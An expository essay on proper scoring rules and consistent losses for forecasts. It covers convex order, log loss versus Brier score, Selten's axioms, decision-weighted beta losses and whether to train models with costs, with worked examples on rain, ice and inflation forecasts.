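*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, by Krüger and Ziegel (2018), gives a version for means of any kind. If the forecaster is calibrated, outcomes average x whenever the forecast is x, so the last term of Savage's formula, f′(x)(y − x), averages to zero. The expected loss is therefore

average of f(outcome) − average of f(forecast).

Only the second term differs between forecasters. One calibrated forecaster does at least as well as another under every consistent loss exactly when the average of f over its forecasts is at least as high for every convex f. Statisticians call this the convex order, and for yes/no events it is the Blackwell order again. It requires the forecasts to be more spread out in a stronger sense than having a larger variance. The generalist does better under squared error because its forecasts have the larger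 variance, 0.09 against 0.08, but only the specialist's forecasts reach 0% and 100%.

In the early 1980s, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg developed the same comparison for weather forecasters and called it refinement. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, retells their example of two calibrated forecasters. The least refined forecaster possible always says 50%, and the most refined always says 0% or 100% and is right. Masnadi-Shirazi argues that two calibrated forecasters who make full use of the same data must issue the same forecasts, so a difference in refinement must come from different data. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the theory to outcomes with more than two possible values.

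### How often forecasters are comparable

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) stress in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* that the Blackwell order is partial and leaves many pairs of predictors unranked, even when both are perfectly calibrated. They then measure how far apart such pairs are.

*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, by Delong and Wüthrich (2026), suggests that consistent losses seldom all agree on a ranking. They use Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total forecast comes from the lowest 10%, 20% and so on of the forecasts. If the Lorenz curves of two calibrated forecasters do not cross, all consistent losses rank the forecasters in the same order, but Delong and Wüthrich call such curves "very rare in practice". They also prove that the Lorenz curves of two calibrated forecasters cross exactly as often as their Murphy diagrams.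 The generalist's and specialist's curves cross twice on both plots. When the curves cross only once, Delong and Wüthrich can still establish a ranking for a narrower class of losses.

Popular losses can often rank models the same way even though it is rare for all losses to do so. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers of nine designs on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, and recalibrated them at many stages of training. Across these versions, classification error, log loss, the Brier score and the spherical loss rose and fell almost in proportion to each other. This is expected when most of the variation is between early and late stages of the same kind of training, so it is weaker evidence about models that are equally good overall but have different strengths. Some models still did not fit into a single order. When Lu and colleagues compared the models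 under all of these losses, they plotted only the largest group that every loss ranked the same way.

Krüger and Ziegel found two financial forecasts whose ranking does not seem to depend on which consistent loss is used. Both predict the daily volatility of the Dow Jones index. One uses the VIX, a measure of expected volatility based on option prices, and the other uses the size of recent returns. Over 3,580 trading days, their tests found no significant miscalibration in either forecast. The VIX forecast accounted for 64% of the variance in the outcome, and the returns forecast for 48%. A test over all consistent losses rejected the hypothesis that the returns forecast dominates, but did not reject the hypothesis that the VIX forecast does.

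### Agreement without nested information or calibration

Patton identifies an exception. If the outcome and both forecasts are normally distributed with the same mean, and both forecasts are calibrated, then every loss in the family with parameter a ranks the forecasts the same way as mean squared error, even if their information is not nested. Krüger and Ziegel extend this to every consistent loss. The result holds because a wide normal distribution is a narrow one plus noise, so the forecast with the larger variance is always higher in the convex order, and for calibrated forecasts it also has the lower mean squared error. This is why Patton needed an example as lopsided as a rare crisis to show the effect of non-nested information.

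In another example from Krüger and Ziegel, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with mean zero and the same distribution, which need not be normal. One forecaster sees the first two and forecasts their sum, and the other sees only the third. Their information doesn't overlap, but the first forecaster does better under every consistent loss.

But normality does not make the ranking independent of the loss unless the forecasts are also calibrated. The random walk and the two-period average both produce normal forecasts of a normal series, and their ranking still depends on the loss because both produce forecasts that are too extreme.

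All consistent losses can sometimes agree on how to rank miscalibrated forecasters. Krüger and Ziegel consider two forecasters who have the same information. Each takes the best forecast given that information and adds errors that are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the remaining uncertainty. If one forecaster makes errors above any given size less often, that forecaster ranks higher under every consistent loss. This could describe two methods that estimate the same correct model with different precision, so estimation error alone does not always cause a reversal.

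A miscalibrated forecaster can even dominate a calibrated one. Feng and colleagues compare a forecaster who always says 50%, the true long-run frequency of rain, with one who is certain and correct on 99% of days. On the remaining days, the second forecaster says 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Every decision-maker does at least as well with the second forecaster, because the certain answers improve decisions far more than the small errors near 50% worsen them.

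### A geometry with only one consistent loss

Unlike in the cases above, the forecasters do not have to satisfy any condition in a setting that Navas (2026) identifies in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, because only one loss is available. The forecasts there are sets of shares that add up to one, such as probabilities for several categories, and the exception depends on a different notion of average.

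The ordinary average of several such sets is the point that minimizes the average squared straight-line distance to them. One can also measure distance along a curved surface. Taking the square root of each share places every set of shares on a sphere, and the Fisher–Rao distance is measured along the sphere's great circles:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

The Fréchet mean is the point with the lowest average squared distance. Navas proves that with three or more categories, half the squared distance is the only consistent loss for the Fréchet mean within a broad class of smooth losses, apart from rescaling and terms that depend only on the outcome. All consistent losses in this class therefore rank forecasters in the same order, however poor their models and whatever information they have.

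The uniqueness comes from curvature. In flat space, one can reweight the slope of squared error in infinitely many ways and still get the slope of some loss, which produces Savage's family. On the sphere, only constant reweightings work. With two categories, the surface shrinks to a curve, which can be straightened without distorting distances, so there are again infinitely many choices. Navas also studies a range of geometries between the ordinary one and others, most of which have no consistent loss.

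However, the Fréchet mean is a different target from the true probabilities. Navas gives an example with three categories whose true probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%. The table shows the regrets of two forecasts under the Brier score and log loss. The last column shows each forecast's expected loss minus that of the true probabilities, where the loss is half the squared Fisher–Rao distance from the forecast to the category that occurs.

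| Forecast | Brier regret | Log-loss regret | Fisher–Rao difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.0150 | 0.0367 | 0.090 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.0096 | 0.0843 | −0.021 |

The Brier score and log loss rank the two forecasts in opposite orders, as they can with any number of categories. The Fisher–Rao loss ranks the second forecast above both the first and the true probabilities, so it is not a proper loss for probabilities. Its optimum in this example is about 48%, 48% and 4%. Someone who wants probabilities must still choose among infinitely many proper losses, whereas wanting the Fréchet mean determines the loss.

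## The case for one standard loss

When neither of two forecasters dominates the other, someone has to choose a loss to rank them. One view is that forecasters and evaluators should choose once and then all use the same loss. Some who hold this view argue that log loss or the Brier score has properties that no other proper loss has. Others care more about having a standard than about which loss it is.

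### Locality

A loss is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the first of three runners wins a race. One forecaster had given the runners 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 44%, 28% and 28%. Log loss ranks the forecaster who gave the winner 50% first. The Brier score, summed over the three runners, is 0.50 for that forecaster and 0.47 for the other, so the forecaster who thought the winner less likely ranks first. The Brier score isn't local, because it also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the losers. The spherical loss gives the same order as the Brier score, for the same reason.

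With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only smooth proper loss that is local, apart from rescaling and terms that depend only on the outcome. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits this result to Bernardo in 1979, while *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

A sketch of the proof shows why the number of outcomes matters. Let s(p) be the loss when the forecaster gave probability p to what happened. At an honest forecast, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged, so q s′(q), where q is an outcome's probability, must be the same for both outcomes. With three outcomes, the second probability can vary while the first stays fixed, so q s′(q) must be a constant. That makes s(q) a multiple of −log q, plus a constant.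 With two outcomes, fixing one probability fixes the other, so the argument fails. Every loss for a yes/no event is local, so locality gives no reason to prefer either log loss or the Brier score for a forecast of rain.

### Likelihood, codes and bets

Suppose someone starts with even odds on which of two forecasters has the right probabilities. After each event, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of the final odds is therefore the difference between their total log losses. Bickel cites work by Robert Winkler showing that log loss is the only scoring rule consistent with this way of weighing evidence. But the calculation assumes one of the forecasters is right. If both are wrong, the odds still favour the one with the lower log loss, who may not be the more useful one.

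Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that log loss has a direct meaning. In base 2, it is the number of bits an ideal code based on the forecast would need to record the outcome. A forecaster with an advantage of one bit per event typically gave twice as much probability to what happened.

The difference in log loss is also a rate of return. A Kelly gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. If a bookmaker sets fair odds from a different forecast, each event multiplies the gambler's money by the ratio of the two probabilities for what happened. In the earlier example, an event had a true probability of 10%, and a forecast of 1% had lower Brier regret than a forecast of 20%. If the bookmaker used the 1% forecast and the gambler used the 20% forecast, the gambler's money would grow 20-fold when the event happened and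 shrink by 19% when it did not, for a long-run growth rate of about 11% per event.

Few people use forecasts this way, though. Du concedes that anyone who can specify how a forecast will make money could measure that instead of log loss, and notes that Jose and Winkler have interpreted the spherical and quadratic scores as profits in other decision problems. Du defends log loss because the right measure is usually hard to specify, and bits are meaningful even when it hasn't been specified.

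### Near misses and changes of scale

Du illustrates the disagreement between proper losses with an outcome that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one states a standard deviation of σ > 1 and the other states 1/σ. The table gives their regrets when σ is 2.

| Loss | Wide forecast (2) | Narrow forecast (½) | Better forecast |
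|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.318 | 0.807 | Wide |
| Quadratic score | 0.066 | 0.133 | Wide |
| Spherical loss | 0.056 | 0.056 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 | Narrow |

Du warns against concluding that any of these losses favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

Du objects that the other losses can reward a forecaster who gave the outcome almost no chance. In one example, two forecasts have the same two-humped shape but different centres. When the outcome falls in the gap between one forecast's humps, the CRPS can rank that forecast first, even though it gave the outcome zero probability and the other gave it substantial probability. This happens because the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the forecast's median, whether or not the forecaster thought the median likely.

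Someone who needs a temperature forecast might not mind, because a forecast of 19 or 21 degrees is nearly right if the temperature is 20. Waghmare and Ziegel list sensitivity to distance as an advantage of the CRPS, and point out that log loss harshly penalizes a low density at the outcome no matter how close the rest of the forecast was. Du replies that the CRPS is sensitive to distance only in a restricted sense, as the two-humped example shows. Both points are correct, since log loss gives no credit for near misses and the CRPS rewards some that don't seem to deserve it.

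Log loss also ranks forecasts the same way when the scale of measurement changes. The power in wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. Converting from speed to power multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between their log losses stays the same. Under the CRPS, the same conversion can reverse the ranking. In Du's example, two forecasts tie under the CRPS when the observed wind speed is 11.5, but after conversion to power they tie when it is about 11.9. For speeds in between, the CRPS ranks the forecasts in one order for speed and the opposite order for power.

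Even so, Du recommends only that evaluators always include log loss, which is a weaker claim than that they should use nothing else.

### Boundedness and Selten's axioms

Supporters of the Brier score first point out that it is bounded. A forecaster who gives 0.01% to something that happens has a log loss of 9.2 for that event, and one who gives 0.0001% has a log loss of 13.8. Their Brier scores are both almost exactly 1. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that critics object to log loss because it has no upper limit and is sensitive to such small differences in probability. Machete answers that forecasters should not give zero probability to possible events anyway. Boundedness alone is also not a reason to choose the Brier score over the spherical loss, which is bounded too.

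A more specific argument comes from Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, who wanted a way to compare the predictive success of rival theories in experiments. Selten proved that the Brier score is the only rule, up to rescaling, with four properties:

- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. This excludes losses that treat errors about one outcome as more serious than errors about another.
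- **Elongational invariance.** Adding an outcome that every forecaster considers impossible, and that never happens, changes nothing. This excludes the version of the Brier score that divides by the number of outcomes.
- **Incentive compatibility.** The loss is strictly proper. This excludes the linear score.
- **Neutrality.** The regret of forecasting p when the truth is q equals the regret of forecasting q when the truth is p. This excludes log loss and the spherical loss.

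The case for neutrality is that a contest between two theories should not favour either in advance. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 50% and the other gives it 1%. The false theory's log-loss regret is 1.61 if the 50% theory is true but 0.64 if the 1% theory is true. Its Brier regret is 0.24 either way.

Neutrality singles out the Brier score only when combined with the other axioms. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the kernel scores, a class of proper losses, all have symmetric regret. This class includes the CRPS and its counterpart for ordered categories such as "cold", "mild" and "hot". The latter violates Selten's first axiom, because swapping "cold" and "mild" changes which errors are near misses. A temperature forecaster has good reason to reject that axiom.

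### From losses to axioms

With three or more outcomes, no proper loss is both local and neutral, so an evaluator has to give up one of these properties. *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* (2009) derives another candidate for the standard, the spherical loss, from a different set of axioms.

Other proposed axioms have fared no better. Bickel recounts that Daniel Friedman wanted losses to be "effective", meaning that a forecast closer to the truth by some fixed measure of distance always has the lower expected loss. Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical scores are effective and conjectured that log loss is not effective under any measure of distance. Robert Nau replied that effectiveness adds only a kind of transitivity that is hard to justify.

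Small changes to an axiom can also allow many more losses. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) studies forecasts of continuous quantities and lets the loss depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome, as well as its height. A large class of proper losses is local in this sense. Some of them can be computed without scaling the density to a total of one, a step that can take a great deal of computation for complex models.

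For yes/no events, choosing axioms amounts to choosing a weight function. Neutrality requires equal weight on every threshold, while log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. Selten's axiom may suit a contest between scientific theories, but it gives the council with an icy road no reason to care equally about every threshold. The axioms make each loss's assumptions explicit, but people who disagree about the loss will probably disagree about those assumptions too.

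### A shared yardstick

A standard loss is useful in practice even if no loss is uniquely correct. If a weather service has used the same loss for thirty years, it can check whether its forecasts have improved, and other services that use that loss can compare their scores with it. But scores also depend on how hard the events are to predict. Even a forecaster who always knows the true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 when every event is a coin toss and 0.09 when every event has a 10% chance. A fair comparison therefore also requires the same events, or at least a common reference forecast.

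A fixed standard also makes it harder to choose a loss for the result it gives. Du warns that people could introduce a score that favours a particular forecasting system, and recommends strictly proper scores to prevent dishonest evaluation. But strictly proper losses still allow considerable manipulation, because when the true probability lies between two forecasts, each forecast wins under some strictly proper loss. A company that sees the results first can look for one that puts its own product ahead. Announcing the loss before collecting the forecasts would prevent this without requiring everyone to use the same loss. However, a company that already knows its product's strengths could still lobby for a favourable loss, and a long-established standard protects better against that.

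Standardizing would do little harm if the choice of loss hardly affected the rankings. Bickel tested this with five years of exams from a graduate course in decision analysis at Stanford University. The 1,030 students answered 15 multiple-choice questions by giving a probability to each of four answers. The instructors graded them by the log score, and Bickel calculated how they would have ranked under the quadratic and spherical scores. Unlike losses, these scores are higher for better forecasts, but this does not affect the comparison. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the students in the same order.

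| Scores compared | Range for single questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic and log | 0.906–0.999 | 0.991 |
| Spherical and log | 0.974–0.999 | 0.992 |
| Quadratic and spherical | 0.948–1.000 | 0.997 |

These correlations are very high, but some students' ranks would still have changed a lot. On one question, replacing the log score with the quadratic score would have lowered a tenth of the students by at least 21% in rank. On every question, Bickel also found cases in which a student could give the right answer a lower probability than a classmate did and still score at least as well under the quadratic or spherical score. Students would probably think this unfair, and Bickel concludes that the log score is the best choice when rank matters.

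Earlier experiments by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein show weaker agreement. When 72 people forecast stock prices, the rank correlation between the quadratic and log scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 over ten sessions. In a weather experiment with 30 people, one participant moved 15 places when the spherical score replaced the log score. Staël von Holstein nevertheless concluded that the scores gave essentially the same rankings.

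Bickel also simulated up to 200 forecasters on questions with two to eight possible answers, and the average rank correlations were all above 0.92. But the simulation left out forecasters who gave the right answer less probability than a uniform guess would, and the log score differs most from the others when forecasters give the right answer very little probability. For questions with two answers the correlations were exactly 1, because on a single yes/no question all three scores depend only on the probability given to the right answer. The scores can still rank forecasters differently when averaged over several questions, as they did with the generalist and the specialist.

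Bickel also argues for the log score on grounds of honesty. Even under a proper loss, a risk-averse forecaster may hedge to avoid a very bad score. Under one standard model of risk aversion, Bickel finds that the log score usually causes the least hedging of the three scores, despite its unlimited penalty. Machete objects that real forecasters need not fit that model. In any case, when the gap between the score for a uniform guess and a perfect score is worth a tenth of the forecaster's risk tolerance, none of the three scores shifts the stated probability by more than four percentage points.

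### Three losses out of infinitely many

Losses easily agree closely when some students know far more than others, as with the image classifiers at different stages of training. This agreement is weak evidence that the losses would agree on the two best students.

For yes/no events, the three popular losses also all have weight functions that are symmetric around 50%, so a threshold of 20% counts as much as one of 80%. Most proper losses lack this symmetry. An example shows how it can hide disagreements like those that Merkle and Steyvers found across a wider range of losses.

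Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half. Forecaster E says 30% on the drier days and is exactly right on the wetter ones. Forecaster F is exactly right on the drier days and says 69% on the wetter ones. E's error is 10 percentage points and F's is 11, at mirror-image positions around 50%, so E ranks first under log loss, the Brier score, the spherical loss and every other strictly proper loss with symmetric weights. But a council that salts its road when the chance of rain is above 25% would make mistakes only if it relied on E, because it would salt on the drier days, when the true chance is 20%. Under the beta-family loss with α = 1 and β = 3, which puts more weight on low thresholds, E's regret is about six times F's.

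## The case for deriving the loss from the use of the forecast

A council that salts its road whenever the chance of ice exceeds 25% can compare two forecasters by working out what following each would have cost it. People who take this approach treat propriety as a minimum requirement, which stops forecasters from gaining by misreporting their beliefs. They choose among proper losses according to how the forecast will be used. Merkle and Steyvers remark that proper losses constrain forecasters much more than they constrain whoever chooses the loss.

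### Naming the target or naming the loss

Gneiting advises anyone who requests a single-number forecast to tell forecasters in advance either the loss or the feature to forecast, such as the mean, and in the second case to use a loss consistent for that feature. Many organisations do neither. In three of four business surveys that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the outcome. This loss favours forecasts well below the mean or median, so a firm that judges sales forecasts by it encourages its forecasters to guess low.

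Forecasters who are told the loss in advance can choose their forecasts to suit it. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows, and also that forecasts will be scored by absolute error, reports the median. That forecaster's absolute error is 0.86, lower than the pessimist's 0.96.

Patton would keep only the first half of Gneiting's advice, that organisers announce the loss they will use. Losses consistent for the mean can rank forecasts differently outside the ideal conditions of Patton's theorem, so Patton wants organisers to name a single loss and to pick one that is consistent for the feature they care about.

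The announcement also helps a forecaster whose model is wrong. Patton gives the example of a straight line fitted to a quadratic relationship, with an input that has a mean and variance of 1. Under squared error, the best line has a slope of 2. Under Patton's family of losses with the parameter a, its slope is 1 when a is −0.5 and 4 when a is 0.25. The flatter line fits better where the input is low and the steeper line where it is high, so the forecaster needs to know which errors will count. Patton adds that in small samples, a fitting method that ignores the announced loss may still do better if its estimates vary less.

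### Ten forecasters and a crowd

Merkle and Steyvers used forecasts from a website where members of the public estimated the chances of world events, such as a change of leader or a new conflict. People picked their own questions, so few had answered the same ones. Merkle and Steyvers found ten who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions, and ranked them under the Brier score, log loss and a member of the beta family with α = 9 and β = 3, whose average threshold is 75%. The table shows the ranks of four of them.

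| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Beta loss (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Each loss ranks a different forecaster first. The rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss is only 0.15, whereas Bickel found correlations above 0.9 for student exams. The beta loss has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the Brier score and 0.31 with log loss. Forecaster 1 comes last under log loss because some extreme forecasts turned out wrong. With only 21 questions, a few surprising events could have changed the ranks under any of the losses, so the exact correlations are unreliable.

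In a larger study, Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people, who had each answered at least eight questions, with the crowd's average forecast on the same questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), which looks like a clear case of the wisdom of crowds. Under a beta loss with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333 (53%).

That loss has an average threshold of about 10%, so it heavily penalizes a low forecast for something that then happens. The crowd's average was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, but it made some bad forecasts when they changed. Individuals predicted change more often, so they avoided some of the largest penalties. Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend this loss. But whenever α and β were equal, as they are for the Brier score and log loss, the average beat just over 80% of people. An analyst who checked only those two losses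 would have concluded that the crowd's advantage did not depend on the loss.

### Forecasts of US inflation

Patton compared one-year-ahead forecasts of US consumer price inflation from the third quarter of 1982 to the second quarter of 2016. The forecasts came from a survey of professional forecasters, a survey of consumers, and the staff of the Federal Reserve, whose published forecasts stopped at the end of 2013. Patton also compared three individual members of the professional survey, identified only by number.

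The comparison used two families of losses, all consistent for the mean. The first has a parameter a, and the second comes from Savage's form with f(t) = |t|^k. Squared error is the case a = 0 in the first and k = 2 in the second. In both, a higher parameter shifts weight towards high inflation. Patton tried values of a from −1 to 1 and of k from 1.1 to 4.

| Pair | Ahead at low values | Ahead at high values | Order flips at |
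|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and consumers | Professionals | Consumers | a = 0.5, k = 3.5 |
| Professionals and Federal Reserve staff | Professionals | Federal Reserve staff | a = −0.2, k = 1.5 |
| Forecasters 20 and 506 | No. 20 | No. 506 | a = 0, k = 2.25 |
| Forecasters 506 and 510 | No. 510 | No. 510 | Never |

Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation best and the consumers worst. Someone whose decisions depend mainly on whether inflation will be high might choose a loss that ranks the consumers ahead of the professionals.

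Their average forecasts suggest why only one pair keeps its order. Inflation averaged 2.8% over the whole period, while the average forecast was 3.4% for forecaster 20, 2.3% for forecaster 510 and 1.6% for forecaster 506. Forecasters 506 and 510 therefore both tended to be too low, 506 more so, while forecaster 20 tended to be too high. This explanation is rough because the forecasters did not all answer in the same quarters.

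Patton tested whether the differences in average loss could be due to chance and could not rule it out in any case. So the study shows that the ranking of these forecasters by average loss on real data depends on the loss used, but not that any of them is truly better than another under any particular loss.

### From a decision to a loss

In a yes/no decision, if acting needlessly does harm c₁ and failing to act when necessary does harm c₂, a decision-maker should act when the probability that action is necessary exceeds the threshold c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Someone who knows only the threshold can work out the ratio of c₁ to c₂. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, a doctor who treats at a 10% risk of disease weighs the harm of a needless treatment at one-ninth of the benefit of a necessary one.

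Medical researchers use this in decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold t. Net benefit is the share of patients who are sick and treated, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are healthy and treated. Suppose a model, used at a threshold of 10%, leads doctors to treat 80 sick and 180 healthy people out of 1,000. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06, the same as if the doctors had treated 60 sick people and no healthy ones.

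*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that net benefit equals the share of patients who are sick, minus the average elementary score divided by 1 − t. The two measures therefore rank models identically at any single threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a perfect model's net benefit depends on how common the disease is, which makes net benefit harder to interpret than the elementary score and hard to compare between clinics.

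When users have a range of thresholds, the weight function can follow that range. Suppose that many councils rely on the same ice forecast, and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. The weight is then 5 inside this range, so that the total is 1, and zero outside it. To compute the loss, raise any forecast below 10% to 10%, lower any forecast above 30% to 30%, and call the result c. Adding up the elementary scores gives

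- 2.5(c² − 0.01) if no ice forms;
- 2.5((1 − c)² − 0.49) if ice forms.

Apart from the constants, this is the Brier score of the clipped forecast. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* derives clipped versions of the Brier score and log loss for any interval of thresholds.

Suppose the chance of ice is 15% on half of all nights and 60% on the other half. Forecaster G says 25% on the safer nights and correctly says 60% on the others. Forecaster H correctly says 15% on the safer nights but says 80% on the others. The table gives their regrets. Its last row uses a beta loss with the same average threshold of 20%, also scaled to a total weight of 1.

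| Loss | Regret of G | Regret of H |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| Log loss | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| Even weight from 10% to 30% | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Beta loss (2, 8) | 0.0070 | 0.0001 |

G scores clearly better than H under both standard losses, yet every council does at least as well with H, because H's error between 60% and 80% changes no council's decision. Councils with thresholds between 15% and 25% would waste salt on the safer nights if they relied on G. If ice does £10,000 of damage to an unsalted road, relying on G costs the average council £125 a night more than relying on H.

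The weights need not be exact. When Merkle and Steyvers fixed the average threshold of a beta loss anywhere between 20% and 80%, their results changed little with the remaining parameter, though it mattered more at more extreme thresholds. They suggest choosing the average threshold first, then setting α + β by how sure one is of it, since a larger sum concentrates the weight more tightly around that threshold.

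Some researchers also build the thresholds into training. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) fits simple points-based risk scores by maximizing a weighted sum of net benefits over user-specified thresholds.

### Other users and disputed costs

The councils' loss would serve other users badly. H could forecast 35% or 100% on the icier nights without changing its score, because the loss gives no weight to thresholds above 30%. The loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper. A haulier who cancels deliveries when the chance of ice exceeds 70% would cancel on H's forecast of 80%, although the true chance is 60%.

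Giving every threshold a little weight, as the beta loss does, restores strict propriety, but the incentive to report one's true probability may be tiny. Merkle and Steyvers call such losses "practically non-strict". For example, under a beta loss with α = 30 and β = 90, someone who always says 50% gets almost the same score as someone who always says 85%.

A public forecaster may not know who its users are. Johnstone, Jose and Winkler proposed a method that builds a loss from a decision-maker's utility, the value that person places on each combination of action and outcome. Merkle and Steyvers doubt that this method would work for forecasts of world events, because many readers may use the same forecast in different ways. A spread of weights can represent a known mixture of users, but an unknown mixture requires guessing the weights or using a method that avoids choosing them.

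Even when a forecast has a single known use, people can disagree about how bad each error is. A doctor who considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless treatment has a treatment threshold of 5%, while one who considers it four times as bad has a threshold of 20%. Spreading the weight over thresholds from 5% to 20% covers both opinions, but someone must still decide how to distribute it, and that decision can determine which model ranks first. Someone who adopts the Brier score to avoid the argument has also chosen a set of weights, and may never have to defend them.

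In *Scoring in Context*, Douven argues that the purpose of a score can matter more than its propriety. Suppose a student will get an A, a B or a C. David gives these grades probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and Emma gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The student gets a C. The Brier score and log loss both rate David and Emma equally, although David put more probability on the grade next to the right one. Douven considers versions of the Brier score that weight each error by its distance from the truth, and proves that they are all improper. Under one of them, David would expect to do better by reporting 15%, 55% and 31% than his real beliefs. Douven argues that this impropriety matters when the aim is to elicit honest probabilities, but may be acceptable for other purposes.

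The example does not require giving up propriety, however, because the counterpart of the CRPS for ordered categories is proper and gives David 0.37 and Emma 0.61.

### Applying the costs after training

Other researchers agree that costs should govern decisions but would keep them out of training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proposes training a model on a strictly proper loss to learn probabilities, then using the user's costs to set the decision threshold. For example, a company that screens a chatbot's answers could train a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable. If its safety policy became stricter, it could raise the threshold without retraining the classifier.

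The proposal builds on experiments that Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) report in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs. In most versions, errors on one chosen category, such as pneumonia, counted 99 times as much as errors on any other. One group of networks trained on log loss with these weights. Another trained on ordinary log loss, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities afterwards. For a yes/no event with a true probability of q, the adjusted figure is

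99q / (99q + 1 − q),

so a 10% chance of pneumonia becomes 92%.

The networks with ordinary training did better on average in all seven settings, even when the researchers judged both groups by the weighted loss. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.749 with ordinary training and 0.805 with weighted training. The improvement ranged from 1.4% for one lung condition to 27% for pictures of cats. The final classifications improved less, and in two settings they were equally good on average with either kind of training. Autor and colleagues explain that heavy weighting makes a high forecast nearly optimal whatever the picture shows, so telling pictures apart does little to reduce the loss.

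Gans generalizes this explanation. Training determines how widely a model's calibrated forecasts spread, and wider spreads take more data, computing power or model capacity. If putting costs into the loss reduces the gain from spreading forecasts, the trained model will spread them less. Suppose that ordinary training would produce forecasts of 10% and 30%, each half the time, and training with costs would produce 16% and 24%. A user with a threshold of 25% would act half the time with the first model and never with the second. Changing the threshold cannot recover the lost distinction between 10% and 30%. Under Gans's assumptions, training without costs is therefore at least as good for every decision-maker.

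Much of the case for use-based losses survives this argument and the experiments. The weighted log loss is improper, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiments did not test proper losses that put their weight on chosen thresholds. Gans compares proper losses, but the result applies only when one has at least as much weight as the other at every threshold. Log loss has more weight than the Brier score at every threshold, so the result ranks it higher if learning costs stay fixed. If the Brier score were tripled, the result would no longer apply. The result also cannot rank losses that move weight from some thresholds to others, as the councils' loss does.

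Gans's objection is also to training with costs, not to evaluating with them. Choosing between two finished models by the user's costs cannot change what either has learned. The council could therefore accept Gans's advice on how to train its forecasting model and still use its own threshold to decide which finished model to buy.

Applying the costs afterwards requires users who can do it well. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. If using probabilities takes too much effort, a less informative model with the costs built in may lead to better decisions. Gans notes that a designer could often get the same benefit by training the model without the costs and showing users a recommendation or a few risk categories.

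### When the model cannot learn everything

The case for applying costs after training is weaker when the model is misspecified, because such a model has to leave out part of the truth. Gans assumes that the forecasts from the two kinds of training are comparable in the convex order, so that one model is at least as informative as the other for every decision. Gans calls this a substantive restriction, and a model with limited capacity can easily violate it.

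Suppose a model can learn either the generalist's or the specialist's pattern of rain forecasts, but not both. Training on the Brier score would produce the generalist's, although the specialist's would better serve a council with a threshold of 20%. Recalibrating cannot help, because both patterns are already calibrated, and the council cannot tell from the generalist's forecasts on which days the specialist would be certain. Training on log loss would produce the specialist's pattern, which suits this council but not a user with a threshold of 50%. The designer therefore needs to know the forecasts' use before training to choose the right loss for either user.

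Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study a similar problem for features such as the variance, which no loss for a single-number forecast can target directly. A forecaster can predict the mean and the average square, then calculate the variance from them. The total loss is a weighted sum of two losses, one for each prediction. If the model can match both numbers, the weights don't change the best fit. For more restricted models, Hu and Kash find in simulations that the target feature is often estimated best when one of the weights is zero.

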